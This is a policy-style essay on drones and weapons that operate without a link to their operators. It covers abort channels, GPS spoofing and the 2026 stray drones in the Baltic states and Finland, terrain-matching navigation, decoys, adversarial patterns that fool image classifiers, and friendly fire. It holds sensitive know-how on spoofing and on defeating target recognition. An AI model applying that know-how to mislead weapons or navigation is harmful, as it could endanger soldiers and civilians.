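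According to Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters set off toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua reports that they flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which software searched for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video."

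The Ukrainians learned the result, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", only by sending piloted drones over the area afterwards. If one drone hit each of these targets, seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, hit the same truck, or struck something that the later flights did not find. Even the casualty count is unclear, since Small Wars Journal reports two dead soldiers and dev.ua reports several.

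Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The public account comes from one man, who builds drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The story is plausible because it requires no technology that Ukraine lacked in 2024, but nobody has independently checked it.

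The drones had no link from launch, so the exposure time was ten minutes plus the length of the search. Few civilians were probably left so close to the front, so the changes to worry about were Russian soldiers surrendering or Ukrainian soldiers moving forward. In either case, nobody would have known there was a reason to stop the drones or been able to stop them.

A lost link therefore removes observation as well as control, and the loss of observation lasts longer. A force that gives up its links will tend to find little evidence that it needed them. About half of the incidents that CENTCOM admitted on 9 November 2016 had never appeared in public reports. For one of them, a death near Deir Ezzor, Oakford thinks the command probably relied entirely on aircraft video and other internal intelligence. Without such video, that death would be missing from the record and the estimate of r would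 be lower.

Flying without a link also has a military disadvantage. A crew that wants to know whether it hit anything has to fly a second drone, and because that drone's pilot transmits, the crew loses some of the safety it gained by not transmitting on the first flight.

### The abort channel as a weakness

An enemy who hacks the channel that carries abort orders, or copies its codes, could switch off weapons in flight. Nuclear strategists have long argued about this risk. Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays, but the US Strategic Air Command refused to put them on operational missiles. Its commander, General Thomas Power, feared that people with inside knowledge could use such a device to "dud" the weapon. As a result, nobody can recall an American nuclear missile after launch, although a 1971 agreement with Moscow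 commits each side to make every effort to render harmless a missile launched by accident.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel responded to the objection that an enemy could trigger a missile's destruct system. He proposed that each missile hold a random 32-bit number and destroy itself only on receiving the same number. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so if the missile accepts no more than 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about one chance in 43 million of destroying it.

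Interception is harder to rule out, because the missile and its control centre have to change the code from time to time. In Frankel's scheme, the missile field combines the new code with a second random number, known only to the field and the centre, and transmits the result. An eavesdropper receives what looks like a third random number and learns nothing from it.

Spies could still steal the destruct codes, and Frankel conceded that no principle reduces their chances to zero. The remedy was a separate "disable code" that leaders could send once they had irrevocably decided on war. It would permanently turn off the destruct mechanism, making stolen codes worthless. This protects deterrence but gives up recall during the war, which is when a drone force would want it.

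Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, think that modern encryption has made a secure one-way link practical. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia. A signal could reach it for most of that time, until hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio for up to a minute. The data rate hardly matters, because Frankel's code takes less than a second to send even at the 50 bits per second of a GPS signal.

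Abort codes would be harder to protect on drones than on nuclear missiles, because drones crash and the enemy takes them apart. If a fleet shared one code, the enemy could use a single captured drone to abort all the others. Every drone would therefore need its own code, and an army that uses more than a million drones a year would have to manage more than a million codes. A forged abort would do much less harm, however, because the army would lose one cheap drone rather than its country's nuclear deterrent.

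Encryption prevents forged abort messages but doesn't prevent jamming. A short message is easier to protect against jamming because it can be sent slowly. If an abort-only channel sends its bits 100 times more slowly than the steering link, the receiver collects 100 times as much energy from each bit and can tolerate roughly 100 times as much jamming. In the earlier example of a 1-watt operator and a vehicle 11 km away with a 10-watt jammer, the steering link broke when the weapon was 4.8 km from the vehicle. The abort channel would last until the weapon was about 780 metres away. With frequency hopping, it would last until about 260 metres, some ten seconds before impact.

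The pilot still has to see a reason to abort, and hills or the radio horizon can cut off the video feed even when jamming does not. A jammed abort channel leaves the force no worse off than having no channel, provided that the weapon continues its attack when it receives no signal.

### What a weapon can do when nobody can reach it

Designers can replace some of the lost recall with rules that the weapon applies by itself. The simplest is a timer. Suppose that a searching drone finds a target after an hour on average, that a lasting change comes once every two hours on average, and that any attack after such a change is wrongful. Out of 100 launches:

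| Timer | Rightful strikes | Wrongful strikes | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 52 | 11 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 21 | 1 | 78 |

Cutting the time limit from eight hours to one prevents two-thirds of the wrongful strikes but less than a quarter of the rightful ones. Shrinking the search area had no such advantage in the earlier example, because it reduced harm and benefit together. A shorter time limit works better because the commander's information gets steadily worse after launch, so the last hours of a long search contribute most of the harm. It does not protect against brief changes, such as a bus stopping by the target for two minutes.

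Many civilian drones are programmed to return when they lose their communication link. On an attack drone, this rule would let the enemy stop an attack by jamming the link. For the 100 drones with terminal autonomy in the earlier example, it would block about 74 legitimate strikes to prevent one mistake. The rule makes more sense before the drone has locked onto a target. Even then, it sends an armed aircraft back toward its own crew, relying on satellite navigation that the enemy may be jamming or spoofing.

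A weapon can also disarm itself when it fails to confirm a target. This would deal with the tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It would probably have made no difference in the 13 American strikes, because the target was still there but other people had come near it. Software that looked for bystanders would be a closer substitute for a pilot, but like a pilot, it would be too late to spare a motorcyclist who appeared two seconds before impact.

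*The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*, an article in The National Interest, describes the Navy's exploration of a submarine-launched missile that would destroy itself without an outside command if it went off course during a test flight. This is a sound way to catch a stray missile because a computer can measure its distance from the planned path. There is no comparable measurement for whether an attack that is still on course has become wrong.

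### The recordings that would settle it

Official statistics focus on harm. The Department of War's (2026) latest annual report on civilian casualties, issued in August, bases its figures on cases in which the department judged that civilian casualties were more likely than not. Such figures leave out successful aborts, because those harm nobody. To measure the value of recall, an armed force would have to publish how many weapons it launched, how many its operators called off, why, and how many seconds before impact.

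The evidence to estimate how often a weapon with terminal autonomy would need to be called off probably already exists. Fibre-optic drones send video until they hit, so reviewers could watch the last 20 seconds of each flight and count how often something appeared that should have stopped the attack. If a random sample of 1,000 recordings contained no such case, the true rate would very likely be below 0.3 percent. Clips posted online would not be a suitable sample, because units post the ones that went well.

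Weapons that search for hours need a different study, which does not require launching any. A surveillance drone could watch places where a commander would have been willing to send such a weapon, and analysts could record when each place stopped being lawful to attack and whether it became lawful again. They would need to study open sea, evacuated front lines and inhabited towns separately, because r may differ between them by far more than a factor of ten.

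## Whether false signals and decoys can turn the weapon

Some changes that should stop an attack happen by chance, such as a bus pulling up. An enemy can also cause a mistaken attack on purpose, by spoofing the weapon's satellite navigation or setting out decoys.

### How a false signal bends the flight path

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its distances to satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time of transmission, and the receiver multiplies the signal's delay by the speed of light to get the distance. It uses four distances to calculate three coordinates and a correction for its own clock. An error of one microsecond in a delay changes the distance by about 300 metres.

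A spoofer transmits imitations of these signals. It needs little power, because the real ones are very weak by the time they reach the ground, as the Finnish transport and communications agency, Traficom, points out in *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*. Once the receiver locks onto the stronger copies, the spoofer changes their timing, and the calculated position drifts away from the true one.

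The autopilot then bends the drone's real path, because it steers to keep the calculated position on the planned route:

true position = planned position − false shift

If the receiver reports a position 20 km too far east, the drone flies 20 km too far west, while its log shows it on course.

A sudden jump of 20 km would be easy to detect with inertial sensors. A gradual shift would be harder to detect, because a false position that moves away no faster than the inertial drift in the earlier example looks like ordinary sensor error. Such a shift can still reach 16 km after half an hour.

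*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in the New Mexico desert in which false GPS signals made a small hovering helicopter appear to rise, so its autopilot sent it down. A safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground, but nobody could do this for a drone without a link. Even a link would not help if it carried only the drone's reported position, because the operator would see the drone on course. To detect the error, the operator needs the camera picture or a separate radar fix on the drone.

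Builders can make spoofing harder with a multi-element antenna that cancels signals from particular directions. This works because satellites are overhead and most spoofers are near the horizon. Russia's Geran-5 attack drone carries such an antenna, according to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Antennas of this kind can cancel only a few sources at once, so the defender can respond by adding transmitters.

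Electronic defences can turn much faster weapons too. РБК-Україна, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine's Lima system this year diverted two ballistic missiles from a government site in Kyiv into the Dnipro. The river runs through the middle of the city, so a slightly different course could have landed them among apartment blocks.

### The drones that strayed into the Baltic states and Finland

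In March 2026 Ukraine attacked Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, five times in ten days (Petric 2026, *Russia very unlikely to escalate after Ukraine uses NATO airspace*). Some of the drones ended up in four NATO countries.

The first drone came down on 23 March near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania. Lithuanian radar had not detected it, according to Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*. At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, another hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, and exploded. It hurt nobody and did not interrupt the electricity supply. The same night, another crashed in Latvia's Kraslava district. Four more, all carrying explosives, came down in southeastern Finland in March and April without causing injury or damage.

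On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. One exploded at an oil storage site in Rezekne, nearly 50 km from the border, and damaged four empty tanks. Prime Minister Evika Silina said that the armed forces had been too slow to deploy anti-drone systems, and her defence minister, Andris Spruds, left office on 10 May. His party then withdrew its support, and Silina resigned on 14 May, according to the timeline in Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). In *Latvia scrambles NATO jets in latest Baltic drone alert*, Hallam (2026) describes the coalition as already fragile, so the incident triggered its collapse but was not the only cause.

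A Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May. NATO said its Baltic air mission had never before fired a missile in defence of the alliance, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The next day Lithuanian lawmakers took shelter underground as a drone approached Vilnius. A French jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June. A false alarm on 15 May led the Finnish authorities to tell 1.8 million people around Helsinki to stay indoors and to suspend flights at the capital's airport. The armed forces later said no drone had entered Finnish airspace, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports.

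Officials were usually surer of where a drone came from than of what had turned it.

| Incident | Whose drone | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, 23 March | Ukrainian, confirmed by the prime minister | Analysts think Russian electronic warfare likely |
| Auvere, 25 March | Ukrainian, according to early statements; prosecutors could not establish it | Not established |
| Finland, March and April | Ukrainian, established by investigators | Jamming and weather, according to investigators |
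| Rezekne, 7 May | Ukrainian, confirmed by Kyiv | Deliberate diversion by Russia, according to Kyiv |
| Estonia, 19 May | Suspected Ukrainian; Kyiv apologised | Redirection by Russia, according to Kyiv |

Finland's investigation offers the best evidence on the cause. Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, reports that police and border guards blamed strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland together with the wind. They did not mention false signals, and the drift can be explained without them. A drone that loses its satellite fix and holds a compass heading cannot measure the wind, so a crosswind of 8 metres per second carries it 29 km off course in an hour.

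The Finnish account does not fully explain how the drones reached Finland. The air force first identified a large AN-196, but the wrecks were smaller drones with an estimated range of about 700 km. According to Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery*, a Finnish colonel said that these could not have reached Finland from Ukraine, and an expert suggested that Ukrainians might have smuggled some into Russia or Belarus. The investigators still concluded that all four had come from Ukraine.

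Estonia's prime minister had described the Auvere drone as part of a Ukrainian counterattack, but prosecutors closed the case in October because the explosion had left too little evidence to identify the drone, as Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports. The prosecutors found no sign that anyone had meant to attack Estonia.

Kyiv goes further than the Finns and says that Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO territory. A foreign ministry spokesman told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to prove it, but Ukraine has not published any. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that one night some drones over Estonia did not fly in straight lines, which suggested Russian misdirection. That is consistent with spoofing, but a jammed drone that regains its satellite fix and turns back toward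 its route would also fly a crooked path.

Aiming a spoofed drone at a chosen place is much harder than disrupting its navigation, because the spoofer has to know where the drone really is and keep it locked onto the false signal for most of the way. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and suggests that navigation errors from electronic disruption explain most cases. When a Ukrainian drone crashed in Estonia in August 2025, the head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russia was jamming to shield its own sites, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia after Russian GPS jamming*. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine also contributes to the problem by flying close to the Baltic border because Russia will not want to fire toward NATO.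 Ukraine denies this. There is good public evidence of interference, but not of deliberate steering.

No government has published the share of launches that strayed. Russia claimed to have shot down 56 drones over the Leningrad region on 25 March and 31 near the ports on 29 March, according to Petric. At least two drones came down in Estonia and Latvia on the first date and two in Finland on the second. Adding these four to the 87 Russia claimed gives a total of 91, of which about 4 percent strayed. This estimate depends on Russian claims and omits drones that reached the ports, which would lower the share, and drones that crossed a border and flew out again, which would raise it. *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) counts incidents from the start of 2025, but it mixes Ukrainian drones with Russian ones.

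Either way, the figure misses most of the weapons that interference diverted. Countries west and north of the Gulf of Finland announce the drones that come down on their territory, but drones pushed east fall in Russia and are not counted. The people who launched these drones had set exact coordinates, which is a more specific choice of target than sending a drone to search for one. Interference sent the drones elsewhere, and no one could call them back or disarm them.

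### Steering by stored pictures of the ground

Both sides are trying to navigate without satellites. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a system called Susanin on Russia's newer Geran drones. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation.

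In flight, a camera photographs the ground. Software usually slides the new picture across the stored one, scores the similarity at every offset, and takes the best match as the drone's position. The drone receives no signal from outside, so there is none to jam or spoof.

The method needs ground with distinctive features. A snowfield looks the same at every offset, so no match stands out, and a grid of similar streets may produce several good matches. Kryzhanivska lists fog, heavy rain, darkness, open water, steppe and desert as conditions in which Susanin works badly or not at all. New buildings, floods or felled forest can make the stored pictures outdated.

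If the drone finds no match at a checkpoint, it flies on to the next using inertial sensors. Suppose checkpoints are ten minutes apart. With the same sensor error, the drone arrives 1.8 km off, which the software can correct if it searches a wide enough area. If fog hides that checkpoint, the error at the next one is 7.2 km, because it grows with the square of the time since the last match. A few missed checkpoints can therefore put the drone outside the area it has pictures of.

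Susanin also uses satellite navigation to narrow the area it has to search, so a spoofed position could still make the software look for a match in the wrong place. Whether that would happen depends on which sensor the designers gave priority over the others, and Russia has not published that.

Most of these countermeasures only stop the drone from working out where it is. To redirect it, a defender would have to make the ground below match the wrong part of its map. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when crews lit lamps and fires in open country to draw German bombers away from towns. A Ukrainian presidential adviser warned in October that the country may have to take the simpler step of switching off lights on roads and highways if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry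 cameras that read the ground*. Stanovych adds that Russia is also studying navigation by the earth's magnetic field.

Stored pictures would have only partly helped the drones that strayed in March. They would have been useful over Russian towns and roads, but less so over the Gulf of Finland, where the ports lie, and over ground that was still partly frozen. Finnish border guards found one of the drones on a frozen lake.

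### Dummies, camouflage and printed patterns

A weapon that reaches the right place can still attack the wrong object. Recognition software compares the camera picture with patterns it has learned from labelled images, and gives each object a score for each class. A searching drone attacks when the score for a target class passes a threshold. The enemy can camouflage a real tank to lower its score, or set up a dummy that scores high enough to be attacked. Additional Protocol I expressly permits camouflage and decoys as ruses of war, so anyone who launches such a weapon has to expect them.

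Another method uses an adversarial pattern, an arrangement of colours and shapes that a computer works out to change another program's answer. The pattern need not look like anything to a person. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The targeted software classified it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in 85 percent of video frames from a moving car.

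Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that such patterns would rarely matter, because most stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) answered part of this objection in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by designing a pattern to work from many viewpoints and printing it on a plastic turtle. In 100 photographs from different angles, the software labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) made parked cars much harder for software to find from above by laying printed patterns on and around them.

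The turtle is the most worrying of these results for civilians, because the pattern made the software mistake a harmless object for a weapon. But all these tests used civilian software, and most were done at short distances. An FPV drone's camera might have a picture 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, each pixel covers 0.9 metres and a seven-metre tank is about eight pixels long, so a detailed pattern would blur into a single shade. At 50 metres, the tank is nearly 80 pixels long and the pattern becomes visible, but a drone flying at 25 metres per second is then two seconds from impact.

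Crude dummies are the more practical threat because a plywood tank and a steel one also look much alike at eight pixels. The BBC reported in 2025 that Ukrainian volunteers were building wooden howitzers for about $500 to $600 each. The volunteers said that soldiers kept screwing one back together and that it had survived at least 14 hits by Russian Lancet drones, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

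Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres made it hard for many recognition programs to identify an aircraft. In June 2025, the drones of Operation Spiderweb still hit bombers that had tyres on them. This is weak evidence about whether tyres fool software, because pilots were steering at least some of the drones by video.

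Decoys were still common in 2026. On the night of 7 to 8 August, Russia sent 151 drones at Ukraine, a mix of attack drones and unarmed-looking Parodiya decoys, and the defenders shot down 135, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Russia would have little reason to keep sending decoys if Ukrainian crews could tell them from attack drones and let them pass. Some decoys are themselves dangerous. The drone that exploded in a Bulgarian field on 8 August, about 200 metres from a gas compressor station in Romania, was probably a Ukrainian Maya decoy with a substantial explosive charge.

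AI can detect some decoys. Software can compare a normal image with a thermal one, in which a wooden gun is cold, and developers can train it on photographs of known dummies. But decoy makers add heaters, and cheap drones often carry only one camera. Much of soldiers' praise for these systems is also for recognising targets, which is different from telling real ones from dummies. According to an account from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade relayed by LB.ua, the brigade's Bumblebee drones use AI to pick out a specific target from a database and pursue it. They could also pick out a dummy, since dummies are built to match entries in that database.

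The software can be useful without being perfect. Suppose there are two dummies for every real gun, the drone meets them in random order, and it accepts 90 percent of real guns. If it also accepts 90 percent of dummies, a third of its attacks hit a real gun. If training cuts the share of dummies it accepts to 30 percent, that figure rises to 60 percent of attacks. The enemy can undo that gain by building six dummies per gun. At $600 each, the dummies cost far less than the drones wasted on them.

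### Human operators are fooled too

Decoys worked long before software chose targets. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the dummies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, so the video link was working and people were watching. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000), published in Newsweek, reported that US Air Force investigators found 14 destroyed Serbian tanks after the 1999 Kosovo war, while NATO had at first claimed 120. NATO defended a figure much closer to its first claim, and decoys explain only part of the gap.

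The reply is therefore fair but incomplete. A critic who counts every drone that hits a plywood gun as a failure of autonomy must also count cruise missiles that hit decoys as failures of human targeting. The important question is whether pilots or targeting software are fooled more often, and no public test has compared them on the same dummies.

The nearest data come from ordinary photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) found in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that, with five guesses per picture, a trained person mislabelled 5.1 percent of 1,500 pictures and the best software of the time 6.8 percent. Later programs did better than the person, but programs do worse than people against deliberate deception. Software misread the patterned turtle in 98 of 100 photographs, though hardly anyone would take it for a rifle. The strongest models of 2026 recognise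 images far better than those older programs, but a cheap drone cannot carry them. The Geran-5 that Ukrainian intelligence examined ran its image navigation on a small Chinese computer comparable to a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's board.

Even if people and software made mistakes equally often, the software's mistakes would be more likely to happen together. Suppose that a new dummy has a 10 percent chance of fooling any given attacker, and a force sends 20 drones. If 20 pilots judge independently, the force wastes two drones on average and has about a one in 140,000 chance of wasting ten or more. If all 20 drones run the same software and see the dummy from similar angles, the dummy will tend to fool all of them or none. The force still wastes two drones on average, but its chance of wasting all 20 is about one in ten.

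Real pilots are less independent than that, since they share intelligence and training. A pilot who sees splinters fly can also warn the next crew within minutes. A drone without a link cannot report back, so the force may use up its stock before it learns why the enemy's guns are still firing. The enemy can also recover a crashed drone, copy its software and test dummies against it in a workshop. But a maker who discovers the trick can correct every copy with one update, much faster than an army can retrain its pilots.

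### What would settle the matter

A fair comparison would put real vehicles and dummies in the same fields and show both to pilots and to software through the same camera, at the distances where drones lock on. If the pilots and the software each had 400 looks, a difference between 30 and 40 percent fooled would be very unlikely to arise by chance, provided that the testers used many different dummies and not 400 views of one. The testers should then give a copy of the software to a team that wants to defeat it, and test again after the team has had a month to build new dummies. If the software's error rate rose sharply, its performance in the first test would be a poor guide to its performance in a war.

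The evidence on false signals may already be in police storage, because a drone's memory can hold both its satellite position and its inertial readings. If the satellite fix disappears over the Gulf of Finland, somebody jammed it. If the fix continues smoothly while the inertial readings show the drone heading elsewhere, somebody spoofed it. The Auvere drone was too badly damaged to identify, but the four in Finland left more to examine. Publishing their logs, if they survived, would show whether Russia only jammed these drones or fed them false positions.

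## Whether a weapon without updates can tell friend from enemy

A drone without a link may attack a friendly truck that has moved since the drone was launched, even if no one is attempting deception. Soldiers also kill their own side with piloted weapons, so the issue is how much more friendly fire a force should expect from a weapon that receives no updates.

### What each method of identification needs

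In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or an aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other platform sends back a code. IFF has five modes, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). In the 2003 Iraq war, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted.

A correct transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or jamming may have blocked the query. In principle, an attack drone could carry its own interrogator and query a vehicle directly, without a link to its operator. But the drone and the vehicle would both have to transmit, which helps the enemy find them. A friendly vehicle that jams enemy drones might also block the exchange. Soldiers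 on foot generally carry no transponder.

Blue-force tracking is a network that reports and updates the positions of friendly units. Ukraine does this through Delta, a digital battle map that shows both sides' forces in close to real time, according to the think tank CEPA. StrategyPage's *Winning* credits the map with a dramatic fall in cases of Ukrainian drones and artillery hitting Ukrainian soldiers, though the size of the fall is hard to know. CSIS found that Ukraine's long-term aim is to give every autonomous system access to such a live picture.

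A drone without a link has only the friendly positions that its crew loaded before launch, which soon go out of date. A friendly vehicle moving at 5 metres per second could be 100 metres from its recorded position after 20 seconds, 3 km away after ten minutes and 18 km away after an hour.

Visual recognition needs no signal, so it still works on a drone without a communication link. But it can only tell friend from enemy if the two sides' equipment looks different. The ZIR software that CSIS profiled sorts what it detects into infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Both sides have all of the military types, so these categories don't separate friend from enemy.

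Kate Bondar of CSIS, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, said that software could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one "has not been solved". She partly blamed training footage from cheap analogue cameras. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* describes an effort to teach drones to recognise Russian soldiers by their uniforms and the way they move.

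Painted markings help only at close range. With the 640-pixel camera in the earlier example, each pixel covers 0.9 metres at 500 metres, so a one-metre-wide cross on a vehicle's side is only about one pixel wide in the image.

### The Patriot battery that was working alone

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery, a ground-based air defence unit, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado's radar track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

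The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace. The British inquiry counted this isolation among the causes, and thought that a crew with a better picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The isolation may also explain why the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft had a working transponder. A connected crew could have known that the two were flying together.

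Better communications might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, in which case the Mode 1 codes would probably have made no difference. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq might have had.

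The crew also had little time to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says less than ten seconds. The crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

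Two more incidents followed within two weeks. On 25 March a Patriot battery targeted a US Air Force F-16, and the F-16 fired on the battery's radar. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. On 2 April a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

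The Tornado case is relevant to drones without a link because the Patriot battery relied on much the same things: its own sensor and criteria programmed in advance. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". The case is not direct evidence about drones that choose their own targets, because a crew decided to fire, although the Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic.

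### What the 18 percent measures

Hawley gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war as 18 percent of engagements. US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, the Tornado and the F/A-18, so two of their 11 engagements were friendly fire. The F-16 incident does not count because the Patriot was the target. With so few engagements, a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent would be statistically consistent with these results.

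The 18 percent is the share of Patriot engagements that were friendly fire, not the share of friendly aircraft shot down. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. That error rate is very low, but it still produced two friendly-fire engagements for every nine correct ones because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if 1 percent of friendly aircraft had failed to answer an IFF query, there would have been 40 such aircraft for every enemy missile.

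In response, Britain planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. The head of RAF Strike Command also wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. It also called for safe return corridors, better data-sharing and more control for operators.

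The US Army wrote new Patriot software and tried moving the firing decision to a larger team at battalion headquarters. Hawley reports that in a test around 2006, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". He thinks poor training was a large part of the problem, so the result does not show that the new equipment was useless.

McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), adds two requirements: a second way to identify an aircraft when the main one fails, and a way to end an engagement after launch. Few of the proposed fixes would help a drone without a link. Its makers can narrow the criteria for attack, and its crew can keep it out of a corridor, but nobody can send it new data or stop it in flight.

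### How many of the strikes would hit friends

The same arithmetic applies to a drone that searches for vehicles. Let f be the friendly share of the vehicles present, p the chance that the software recognises an enemy vehicle as hostile, and q the chance that it calls a friendly one hostile. Then

friendly share of strikes = f × q ÷ (f × q + (1 − f) × p)

Suppose the software recognises 80 percent of enemy vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of friendly ones for enemies. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are friendly, drones that meet all of them will attack an average of 2.5 friendly vehicles and 760 enemy ones, so about 0.3 percent of the attacks will be on friendly vehicles. If 500 are friendly, the drones will attack an average of 25 friendly vehicles and 400 enemy ones, and the friendly share of attacks will rise to about 6 percent.

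| Friendly share of vehicles present | Software calls 1% of friends hostile | 5% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 90% |

The last column covers software that recognises types of vehicle but cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones. A weapon using it attacks both at the same rate, so the friendly share of strikes equals the friendly share of vehicles present.

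The assumed 80 percent detection rate is fairly close to the one public figure. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* cites a 2025 statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that Avengers, software connected to Delta, could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video streams. Using 70 percent changes the two results in the worked example only slightly, to 0.4 and 7 percent. The 5 percent assumption affects the results much more and has less evidence to support it, because the ministry's figure does not cover how often the software mistakes Ukrainian equipment for Russian.

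The order in which the drone meets vehicles also matters. If its software starts searching at launch and it passes 20 friendly vehicles on its way to the front, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The drone should therefore start searching only when it is well past its own side's positions.

### When both armies drive the same vehicles

Both armies in Ukraine inherited Soviet equipment, and each captures the other's vehicles. In early 2026 Russian troops used at least two captured M113s, American armoured personnel carriers that Ukraine's allies had donated, in an attack near Pokrovsk. Militarnyi's *Russians Use Captured M113s to Assault Hryshynyne Village* reports that the troops crossed the line of contact and entered the village undetected. Ukrainian drone crews then destroyed one M113 and hit an infantry fighting vehicle, but the other M113 escaped. Trench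 Art, a newsletter on the war, identifies at least one captured Bradley in the same attack.

It is unclear whether the captured M113s' appearance fooled anyone. Defence Blog's *Russia uses captured M113 vehicles in assault* reports that the Ukrainians did not identify them at first, but there was thick fog, which could have hidden any vehicle. The Ukrainian crews later worked out whose vehicles they were, presumably from where they were going and who got out of them.

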